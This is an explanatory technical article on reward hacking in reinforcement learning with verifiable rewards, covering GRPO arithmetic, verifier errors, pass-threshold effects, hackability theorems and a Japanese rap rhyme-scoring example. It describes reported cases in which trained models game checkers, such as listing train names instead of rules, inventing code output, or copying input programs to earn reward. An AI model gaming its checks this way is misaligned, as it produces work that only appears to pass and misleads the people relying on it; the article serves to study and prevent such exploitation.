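# How reinforcement learning exploits a deterministic pass-or-fail score, and how far composite rewards prevent it

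## Deterministic verifiers and how a model is trained on them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by scoring their outputs with a computer program and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The program may compare an answer with a key, run code, or check whether two lines rhyme. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where it can greatly improve performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

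The scoring program, or verifier, is a proxy for what the designer wants, so a model can learn to produce outputs that score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or exploitation. One defence is a composite reward, which combines several checks so that an output that wrongly passes one may fail another. Both the problem and the defence depend on how training uses the score to change the model.

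### From human preferences to programs

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield many different outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Training samples outputs from the policy and gives each a number called the reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable, which requires no worked solutions for the model to copy.

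In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compared outputs, and developers trained a second neural network (the reward model) to predict which output people would prefer. Those predictions then served as the reward for training the policy. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe and gave RLVR its name, replaced the reward model with a deterministic function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and no reward otherwise.

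A program takes little compute to run and needs no human labels. It also seemed safer than a learned reward model. DeepSeek's developers did not use learned reward models in their reasoning training because they had seen policies exploit them in large runs. Their earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that many researchers had made the same assumption and that it often fails.

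### Three verifiers

The simplest verifier compares strings. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the verifier extracts the text between the answer tags, compares it with the reference answer, and returns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the tags doesn't affect the score.

For code, the usual verifier is a suite of unit tests, which run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. DeepSeek-R1's developers scored solutions to programming-competition problems this way. A suite checks the program only on the inputs it contains. A function meant to reverse any string may pass by turning "abc" into "cba" but still crash on an empty string if the suite doesn't include one.

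A phonetic scorer converts text into a sequence of speech sounds and then looks for matching sounds. *DopeLearning* (2015), an early system for generating English rap lyrics, used the speech synthesiser eSpeak for the conversion and looked for matching vowel sequences, ignoring consonants and spaces. The Japanese benchmark *YOMI-Bench* (2026) has a strict pass-or-fail version, in which *hatsumei* rhymes with *kakusei* because both reduce to a-u-e-i, and any other vowel sequence scores 0. Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Constructing a Japanese Rap Lyric Generation Model with GRPO*, gave partial credit for near matches. A designer can turn such a graded score into pass or fail by choosing a pass threshold, the lowest score that earns the full reward.

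### One training step in numbers

Many RLVR projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO can learn from any kind of reward, and DeepSeekMath's own experiments used a learned reward model. RLVR refers only to the source of the reward, so it can also use other algorithms, such as PPO, the older one that Tulu 3 used. PPO needs an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate.

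Suppose the prompt is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used problems of this kind to study verifier errors. The policy produces eight outputs, and an exact-match checker passes three of them.

- The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375.
- The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.
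- The advantage of each output is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A pass gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and a fail gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

The three positive advantages and the five negative ones sum to zero. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.21 and −0.72. This is one reason the estimate depends on convention as well as on group size, as *OR Else* (2026) points out.

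The update then raises the probability of the three passing outputs and lowers that of the five others. To do this, the algorithm multiplies the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one by the advantage, and changes the parameters to increase the total. It also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move far in a single step. Every token in an output has the same advantage, so a pointless remark in a passing solution is rewarded as much as the decisive step. If one of the three passing outputs reached 79.637 through two errors that happened to cancel, it still receives an advantage of +1.29, because the advantage is calculated only from the eight rewards.

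Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rewrote these advantages in terms of the pass rate p: +√((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a fail. With one pass in eight, the lone success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven passes, each success gets +0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65. Rare successes are therefore reinforced most strongly, whatever made them succeed. If all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Groups of eight are common, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that the pass rate can then be measured only in eighths during training. A policy that passes once in a hundred attempts will produce no passes in about 92% of such groups.

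### The KL penalty

Repeated updates can carry the policy a long way from the model that the developers started with. Many recipes therefore charge for that distance, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the form that Tulu 3 uses, training maximises

E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

In this objective, x is the prompt, y is an output sampled from the policy π, v is the verifier's reward, and E is the average over prompts and outputs. The reference π_ref is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes it.

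The KL penalty is often small. Tulu 3's developers gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and used β = 0.05 for their final model with 8 billion parameters. At those values, a passing output that has become a thousand times more probable loses about 0.35 points of its reward. They also found that a lower β let the policy drift further, and that more drift usually meant lower average scores across their benchmarks. Other teams have chosen very different settings. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss and not in the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The coefficient was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so drift was no longer measured from the original model. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Whatever its size, the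 penalty measures distance from the reference and not correctness, so it discourages a new shortcut as much as an equally unfamiliar new method of solving the problem.

### Deterministic, accurate and complete

A deterministic verifier gives the same output the same verdict every time. A fixed program guarantees this, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier is accurate (rarely gives a wrong verdict) or complete (checks everything the designer wants).

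A verifier can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an output that it passes although the output does not do the task, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi's review has cases of both in deterministic verifiers, which repeat any error every time they check the same output. One mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. In the same audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were written differently from the reference but mathematically equivalent to it.

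These are verifier errors in the narrow sense, meaning that the program fails to apply the rule its author intended. Ordinary bugs can cause them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately built a mathematics checker that accepted the first number in a response as the answer, and it passed 100 of 120 incorrect test answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28, and a tight numerical tolerance cut it to zero. Ray also lists code checkers that accept a program for merely printing the expected text, and structured-data checkers that ignore a duplicated field. Stricter code may reject valid answers in an unexpected format.

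In a specification error, by contrast, the program works as written, but its rule omits part of what the task requires. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule separating the eastbound ones from the westbound, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer gave each train the right label, so some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name. Fixing bugs would not have helped, because the labels were right. The researchers had to change the checker's rule, by checking the same answer on a copy of the problem with the trains renamed.

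Formal proof shows that a verifier can be highly accurate but incomplete. The core of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. As Gupta and Joshi note, it does not certify that the statement captures the intended problem. Unit tests are harder to classify because the test runner may work perfectly while the tests define the task only on the inputs they contain. When researchers expanded the tests of the programming benchmark HumanEval eightyfold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%.

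Whether an output counts as a false positive also depends on what the designer wants. A correct answer with nonsensical working is a success if only the answer matters, but a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning.

### Exploitation, mistakes and noise

The accepted set for a prompt is all the outputs that the verifier passes, and training rewards them all equally. The score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the designer's real aim. Exploitation means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, or that harm it. The term does not imply intent. Ray points out that a policy can learn to exploit a verifier from repeated reward feedback, without seeing the verifier's code.

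An honest mistake differs from exploitation. A model that makes an arithmetic error and fails the check gets no reward, and training makes the error less likely. A wrong output that passes once by accident is a false positive, and it becomes exploitation only when training makes such outputs more frequent because they are rewarded.

Random verifier errors do not give the model a pattern to exploit. If a checker passes 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones purely by chance, right outputs earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right outputs still earn more, and wording and format don't affect the average reward unless they change whether the output is correct. In general, the gap is 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate), and learning should survive as long as that stays above zero. In practice, it does not always survive. Gupta and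 Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

A deterministic verifier's mistakes are systematic. They depend on the prompt and the output, so the policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger them. Egashira and colleagues tested this by rigging an arithmetic checker to pass any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models mostly put it before sound reasoning, and their true accuracy rose but stalled below the level reached with clean training. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code and invent its result, and this habit, rather than the word itself, did the damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in this case ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with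 a clean checker.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as reward rising while correctness falls. The "python" case meets that definition, but the "Certainly" case may not, because its accuracy stalled without falling. The broader definition above covers both. The paper's accounting also shows how a run can get worse while its score improves. For example, a verifier might pass 50% of outputs at the start of training, a tenth of them false positives, and later pass 80%, half of them false positives. The reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of outputs that are correct would fall from 45% to 40%.

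## Why a single pass threshold admits shortcuts

A pass-or-fail reward gives every accepted output a 1 and every other output a 0. For a single prompt x, the expected reward is therefore

J = Σ π(y|x), summed over every output y in the accepted set

The pass rate, J, is the total probability that the policy gives to accepted outputs, regardless of how it divides that probability among them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) proved in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy producing only accepted outputs reaches the maximum, J = 1. A policy that always repeats one accepted output therefore scores the same as a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all of them.

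Lochab and colleagues studied the diversity of correct solutions and call every accepted output correct, but their proof uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it applies equally to false positives. Suppose a verifier accepts ten sound solutions and one nonsensical output. Always producing the nonsensical output earns the same reward as always producing a sound solution. Moving probability from a rejected output to the nonsensical one also raises J exactly as much as moving it to a sound solution.

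Equal scores don't explain why a policy would end up producing the nonsense. That depends on how training shifts probability between outputs, and when two outputs are both accepted, the one that was already more likely has an advantage.

### Which accepted outputs grow

The arithmetic is simplest if the policy picks whole outputs instead of building them token by token. Each output i then has an adjustable number z_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all outputs k. If R_i is the reward of output i, the expected reward is J = Σ p_k R_k.

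Raising z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂z_i = p_i R_i − p_i Σ p_k R_k = p_i(R_i − J)

The factor R_i − J is the output's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The factor p_i appears because J is an average over the policy's outputs, so an output the policy rarely produces contributes little to J.

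*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses this gradient to compare two outputs. If training follows the gradient continuously, log(p_i/p_j) changes at the rate p_i(R_i − J) − p_j(R_j − J). When both outputs pass, the rate is (p_i − p_j)(1 − J). This is positive whenever output i is more likely than output j, so the ratio p_i/p_j grows even though both outputs receive the same reward.

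Suppose a policy produces one safe output with probability 5% and a hundred good outputs with probability 0.3% each. The verifier accepts all 101 of these outputs and rejects the remaining 65%, so the expected score J is 0.35. The gradient of J is 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325 with respect to the safe output's logit and 0.003 × 0.65 = 0.00195 with respect to each good output's logit. The safe output's logit therefore rises about 17 times as fast as any single good output's, which is also the ratio of their starting probabilities.

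The equations have an exact solution, because the difference between exp(−z) for the safe output and exp(−z) for a good one stays constant throughout. If the failures consist of very many rare outputs, whose logits barely move, training passes through these stages:

| Pass rate | Safe output | Hundred good outputs together |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 30% |
| 49% | 25% | 25% |
| 83% | 75% | 8% |
| 98% | 97% | 1% |

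The reward rises steadily while the probability of a good output falls from 30% to 1%. If the safe output is a false positive, this is reward hacking even in the narrow sense of reward rising while correctness falls. The safe output earns no more reward than a good one, but it comes to dominate because it starts at 5%, while a hundred good outputs share 30%, an average of 0.3% each.

How far the narrowing goes depends on how the failures are distributed. If the 65% belonged to a single wrong output, training would eliminate it quickly, and the pass rate would reach 99.9% before the safe output became as likely as the hundred good ones. The factor 1 − J would then be tiny, so the ratios would change very slowly.

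Real training estimates the gradient from samples. In a group of eight samples, at least one good output appears 94% of the time, but any particular good output appears only 2.4% of the time, compared with 34% for the safe output. Lochab and colleagues note that an output whose probability is far below one over the group size almost never receives credit, and it loses probability whenever training raises another output. They tested this in a small simulation with a softmax policy, three correct outputs and no KL penalty, and probability concentrated on whichever correct output started with the most. When all outputs started with equal probability, random sampling put one of the correct outputs ahead, and training amplified its lead until it dominated.

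### Competition between strategies

The outputs of a real language model share parameters instead of having separate logits, so reinforcing one output changes the probability of others. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measured this coupling by comparing the gradients of pairs of correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had written for mathematics problems. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other. Huang, Xu and Li call a group of outputs whose probabilities rise and fall together a strategy. The safe output in the example can therefore stand for a family of similar texts with a combined probability of 5%.

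A deterministic verifier gives a single output 1 or 0, but a strategy can pass some of the time, so its R_i can be a fraction. Suppose an honest method passes 60% of the time and a shortcut always passes. The honest method has a positive advantage only while the overall pass rate is below 60%. Once the shortcut lifts the pass rate above that level, training makes the honest method less likely, although most of its answers are right, so the shortcut can displace it while it is still improving.

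### Outputs that pass for every prompt

A correct answer usually passes on only one prompt. The number 79.637, for example, answers one arithmetic problem and fails on nearly all others. But an output that triggers a bug in the checker may pass on every problem, in which case training reinforces it on every prompt.

Suppose a thousand prompts all start with the probabilities in the example, and one shared parameter controls the safe output on all of them. The gradients on that parameter add up to 1,000 × 0.0325 = 32.5, compared with 0.00195 for a good answer that fits a single prompt. This exaggerates the difference, because real models also share what they learn about doing the task properly. Careful arithmetic, for example, helps on a thousand problems too. But it is harder to learn than a fixed phrase and passes less often at the start, so training favors an output that doesn't need to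 depend on the prompt.

Group-relative training then keeps the model from unlearning a shortcut. At a pass rate of 98%, about 85% of groups of eight contain only passes. These groups have zero reward variance, so they contribute nothing to the update, whether the eight outputs are excellent solutions or eight copies of the same trick. Most of the other groups contain a single failure, and the update strongly penalizes that output, even if it was a genuine attempt at a hard problem.

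Training doesn't reinforce a good output that reappears by chance, because it passes like the rest of its group and so has zero advantage. Once every sample passes, the verifier's score no longer pushes the model back towards the intended task. That push has to come from something else, such as a KL penalty, a diversity term or a second check.

### Does collapse come from the objective or from the path of training?

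The KL penalty changes the answer to the question of which accepted outputs grow. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum for one prompt, where π_ref is again the reference policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

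R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

With a pass-or-fail reward, the exponential is the same for every accepted output, so the optimum multiplies their probabilities by a common factor and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. In the example, β = 0.25 would raise the pass rate from 35% to 97%. The safe output would rise from 5% to 13.8% and each good output from 0.3% to 0.83%, so the safe output would still be 17 times as likely as any one good output and account for a seventh of all passes.

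*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same optimum less favourably. Accepted outputs gain probability in proportion to their starting probability, so likely outputs gain the most in absolute terms. The paper also identifies a bias that does change the ratios between accepted outputs' probabilities. If training can reward only the successes it samples, likely successes have a better chance of being rewarded. A hundred samples from the example policy would include the safe output 99.4% of the time but any given good output only 26% of the time.

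Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to collapse, because the objective weights each output's reward by its current probability. They propose dividing that probability out. Their equation is correct for ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax, but it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable. The right-hand side of the equation is zero for accepted outputs once the expected reward J equals 1, so a policy that has reached a broad spread of accepted outputs stays there.

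Repeatedly applying the KL-regularised formula, each time with the latest policy as the reference, can also bring J towards 1 without narrowing the policy. Every round multiplies the probabilities of all accepted outputs by the same factor, so the pass rate approaches 1 while the ratios between those probabilities stay fixed. The pass-or-fail objective therefore permits collapse without requiring it, but the usual training path, with its small gradient steps and finite samples, leads to narrow solutions. A designer can change that path with different sampling or updates, or add a reward term that distinguishes between policies with the same pass rate.

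Preserving the ratios is a limited defence because it keeps false positives at their original share of the accepted outputs, a share that may already be large. It also applies only between outputs with equal rewards. Huang and colleagues proved that if one strategy's average reward exceeds the next best by enough, relative to β, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on that strategy. Their result covers KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties and assumes that the policy chooses a strategy without knowing which attempts will succeed. With Tulu 3's settings, a reward of 10 and β = 0.05, a lead of ten percentage points in pass rate would multiply the leading strategy's relative probability by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

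Their training runs are consistent with this pessimistic view. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes, two of which included a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. Under all five, accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition eventually dropped suddenly. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that the penalty's effect depends heavily on the task. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.3, a small Qwen model kept its original diversity on the PantryPlan task and still had an 82.5% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. On MathIR, the same coefficient reduced that chance to 20.7%, while a method that replayed earlier verified solutions reached 81.6%.

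### What a threshold discards

The accepted outputs discussed so far differed in ways the verifier could not detect. A pass threshold also gives the same reward to outputs that the verifier can tell apart, because the verifier scores quality on a scale but the reward reflects only whether the score reached the threshold.

A pass threshold can mislead training even when quality is measured perfectly. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. One policy always produces outputs of quality 0.55, so it passes every time. Another scores 1.0 half the time and 0.45 the other half. Its average quality is higher, at 0.725, but it passes only half the time, so training on the threshold would favour the first policy.

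In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured the drawback of pass-or-fail rewards on an image task, in which a network had to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, and ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers trained one network on this continuous score and two on pass-or-fail rewards, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. They then measured how often each network's box exceeded three levels of overlap.

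| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.5 | about 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass at 0.75 | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | about 0.39 |

Each network performed well up to its reward's overlap threshold and badly above it. The reward with the lowest threshold gave any box with an overlap above 0.5 the same score as a perfect box, and many more boxes overlap an object loosely than fit it tightly. Sampling more boxes per image during training did not close the gap.

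The comparison is a fair test of the reward because the continuous run used the researchers' own algorithm, TailRL, and the binary runs used MaxRL, which is what TailRL becomes when the reward takes only two values. The task is unusually favourable to graded scores, though, because the score measured exactly what the designers wanted, overlap with the true box. A higher score therefore always meant a better box, which isn't guaranteed when a graded score measures rhyme or style.

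### When a graded score does not help

A graded reward between 0 and 1 is the average of pass-or-fail rewards over all thresholds in that range. An output that scores 0.7 passes every threshold below 0.7 and fails every threshold above it, so if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average is 0.7. Whether grading helps depends on which thresholds it adds.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied this using competitive programming, where a slow program can pass small tests but run out of time on large ones. They trained separate models on rewards that required passing every test below a given input size. The limit was 100 characters for the loosest reward, while the strictest used the full test suite. On hard problems, looser rewards led to more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, and stricter rewards led to more that gave wrong answers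 or crashed. The proportion of problems solved barely changed.

They then tried two forms of partial credit. In the first, a program earned a sixth of the reward for passing all tests in the smallest size band, two sixths for also passing the next band, and so on up to 1 for the full suite. The second gave credit on a continuous scale, based on the size of the smallest test the program failed. Both fell on the same trade-off curve as the pass-or-fail rewards, and the continuous version did slightly worse.

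Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. The partial-credit reward is the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards, so its optimal policy is the geometric mean of the six corresponding optimal policies, rescaled to sum to 1. Partial credit recombines existing verdicts and gives the model no information about why a program failed. Zheng and colleagues offer this explanation only as intuition, because their training had no KL penalty.

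The two experiments can be reconciled by looking at where the graded score added distinctions. In the box task, the continuous score distinguished among outputs above the pass threshold, and the evaluation measured performance there. In the programming task, the strictest reward already required everything that the evaluation did, so partial credit distinguished only among outputs that failed it. Similarly, when the box task was tested at 0.75, the network trained with a threshold of 0.75 matched the one trained on the continuous score. Grading is most useful when outputs that pass still differ in ways the designer cares about and the score can measure.

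A smooth score can also rise without real improvement. Ramasubramanian and colleagues asked a model to rewrite slow programs to run faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so a program twice as fast earned 2. At the start, 74.4% of the model's outputs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Training with GRPO raised correctness above 98% and the average reward to just below 1.0, but the model had learned to copy the input program. Even the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 0.98 times the original speed.

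A faster program scored higher than a copy, but copying had the higher average reward because it reliably earned 1, while attempts at a faster program usually broke something and earned 0. The model trained with TailRL, which gives more weight to rare high scores, kept attempting real rewrites and reached an average reward of 2.92. A graded score removes the tie between a shortcut and good work, but ordinary training can still reinforce the shortcut if attempts at good work often fail.

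### Raising the threshold

Training a policy on a pass-or-fail threshold amounts to training it to imitate whichever outputs passed. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analysed return thresholding, in which a designer turns a graded score into success or failure. He started from a method that collects a policy's successful outputs and trains the policy to imitate them. He showed that one small step of this imitation moves the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a pass-or-fail reward.

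Russo treats the thresholded score as a proxy for the original one. His result compares the improvement from imitating successes under the proxy with the improvement from a faithful version, in which an output scoring 0.8 counts as a success with probability 0.8:

improvement with proxy / improvement with faithful version = (relative spread of success rates under the proxy / relative spread under the faithful version) × correlation

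The relative spread is the standard deviation of success rates across the available actions, divided by their mean. The correlation measures how closely each action's value under the proxy matches its true value. A threshold can speed up learning by separating actions more sharply, but it does harm if the correlation becomes negative.

His example has a hundred options with random scores. Ninety-nine are volatile, averaging 0.5 but tending to score either very high or very low. One special option averages 0.9 and usually scores close to that. At a threshold of 0.75, the special option succeeds about 97% of the time and a typical volatile one about a third of the time, so success rates distinguish the special option more clearly than average scores do. At 0.99, the special option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so imitating successes moves the policy towards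 options with lower average scores.

In language-model training, the options correspond to strategies rather than individual outputs, because a deterministic verifier always gives the same output the same score. A high threshold can favor a strategy that occasionally scores extremely high over one that is consistently good. It also makes passes rarer, and a group of outputs with no passes provides no training signal. No threshold avoids both problems in general.

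### When a fixed score cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether any proxy could be safe to maximise however training proceeds. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, among the policies under consideration, moving from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, the two rewards are unhackable.

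One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

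That proviso is essential, because the pair of rewards becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, for a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

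Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. Their theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, meaning some policy along with every small adjustment of its probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant across all the policies or both rank the policies identically. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because each of those sets also contains an open set.

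By contrast, for a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, except in the special case where the policies' expected action counts all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this second theorem, which had omitted the exception.

When a policy can be any probability distribution over one prompt's outputs, the first theorem implies that a pass-or-fail verifier is unhackable only if the designer's true reward also has just two values and the verifier assigns every output to the right one. A single false positive makes the verifier hackable, as does any quality difference the designer cares about among accepted outputs. With a graded score, the true reward can have more than two values, but the score must match it exactly, up to a change of scale. A composite reward with fixed terms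 and weights is still one fixed score, so the theorem also applies to it.

The theorem applies less directly to language models than this suggests. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 100 trillion three-token beginnings, far more than a typical model has parameters. The model therefore can't adjust the probabilities after each beginning independently, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues showed that infinite policy sets of this kind sometimes allow unhackable proxies and sometimes don't. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't prove that every model can exploit every verifier.

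The definition of hackability also does not predict that training will find an exploit. It counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that no training run would visit. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and at least one rule-based mathematics checker has held up under training. They conclude that preventing hacking requires restricting the available policies or limiting how far training goes.

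*Correlated Proxies* (2024) introduced a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training could leave the model worse than it started. But many policies usually maximise a pass-or-fail score, some excellent and some useless, so the answer depends on which one training reaches.

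## Worked example: scoring rhyme and pronunciation

Rhyme is a property of sound, so a program can measure it without using the meaning of the words. Ogawa and Kawahara trained a Japanese rap model with such a measurement as a reward and added a second term to stop the model from rhyming a phrase with itself. Raters found less repetition after training, but broken outputs rose from 2 in 100 to 17 in 100. The published formulas are detailed enough to show how a meaningless couplet can outscore a sensible one.

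### The format and the practice couplets

The model receives a theme, such as "burn", and writes two lines of lyrics. After each line, it writes the pronunciation in romaji, which is Japanese written in Latin letters. Tags mark the start and end of every part, so the scoring program can find the line endings.

Ogawa and Kawahara avoided existing rap lyrics because of copyright and built their own couplets to train their model before reinforcement learning. A larger language model wrote 88,590 single lines about words from a dictionary. The researchers grouped the lines by their last five vowels, then paired lines within each group whose written endings shared few characters. This gave them 36,766 couplets that rhymed without repeating a phrase.

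The practice couplets combined lines with different themes. One couplet paired a line about affection with a line about regret, and another paired addiction with green peppers. The couplets taught a 3-billion-parameter model the format and the sound of an end rhyme but gave it no practice at writing two lines with a shared theme.

### From two lines to a number

The scorer gets the pronunciation of each line from MeCab, a program that splits Japanese text into words and supplies their readings. It does not use the romaji that the model wrote, so the model cannot gain a rhyme by writing a false pronunciation. The scorer then keeps only the vowels and the nasal *n* that takes a beat of its own in Japanese. The endings *wakiagaru* ("surging up") and *takihanatsu* ("ignite and release") both become a-i-a-a-u, so they rhyme perfectly.

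For less perfect pairs, the scorer calculates a weighted edit distance between the last five symbols of each line. An edit distance is the cost of the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Here the cost of a substitution depends on how different the vowels are: swapping o for u or e for i costs 1, and swapping a for u costs 5. The scorer multiplies each cost by a weight that grows towards the end of the line:

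weight = ((p + 1)/5)³, for positions p = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

The five weights are 0.008, 0.064, 0.216, 0.512 and 1, so substituting the last vowel adds 125 times as much to the distance as the same substitution at the first of the five positions. The rhyme score is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to the largest possible distance, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible match. If the output does not have exactly two lines, or the pronunciation step fails, the score is −1.

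Even this careful design could penalize a wrong last vowel, which listeners notice most, less than a wrong vowel before it. An insertion or deletion has a base penalty of 1 at either end of the sequence and 3 in the middle. If the program follows the published penalties literally, it can handle a final a that should be u by deleting one vowel and inserting the other, for a total penalty of 2 instead of 5. The same mismatch one place earlier can have a penalty of 2.56.

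Four further terms check the form of the output. Each is worth +1 if the output passes and −1 if it fails:

- The tags match the required pattern exactly.
- There are two lines.
- Each line has between 8 and 16 vowels and nasals.
- The two lines differ in length by no more than 4.

The last term penalizes repetition. It takes the set of characters in the last five characters of each line, as written, and calculates the Jaccard index J, which is the number of characters that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. Identical endings have J = 1, and endings with no character in common have J = 0. The total reward is

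R = (sum of the four form checks) + 4 × rhyme − 4 × J

and its maximum is 8.

### Four couplets and their totals

The totals in this table were calculated from the published formulas and examples, assuming that every output passes the form checks. Ogawa and Kawahara do not report these totals.

| Couplet | Form | Rhyme × 4 | Repetition × 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two lines with identical endings | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
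| Sensible lines about irises, with a weak rhyme | 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Collapsed output ending in "toku toku" | 4 | 4 | −1.33 | 6.67 |
| Sensible lines about boiling, with a full rhyme | 4 | 4 | −0.44 | 7.56 |

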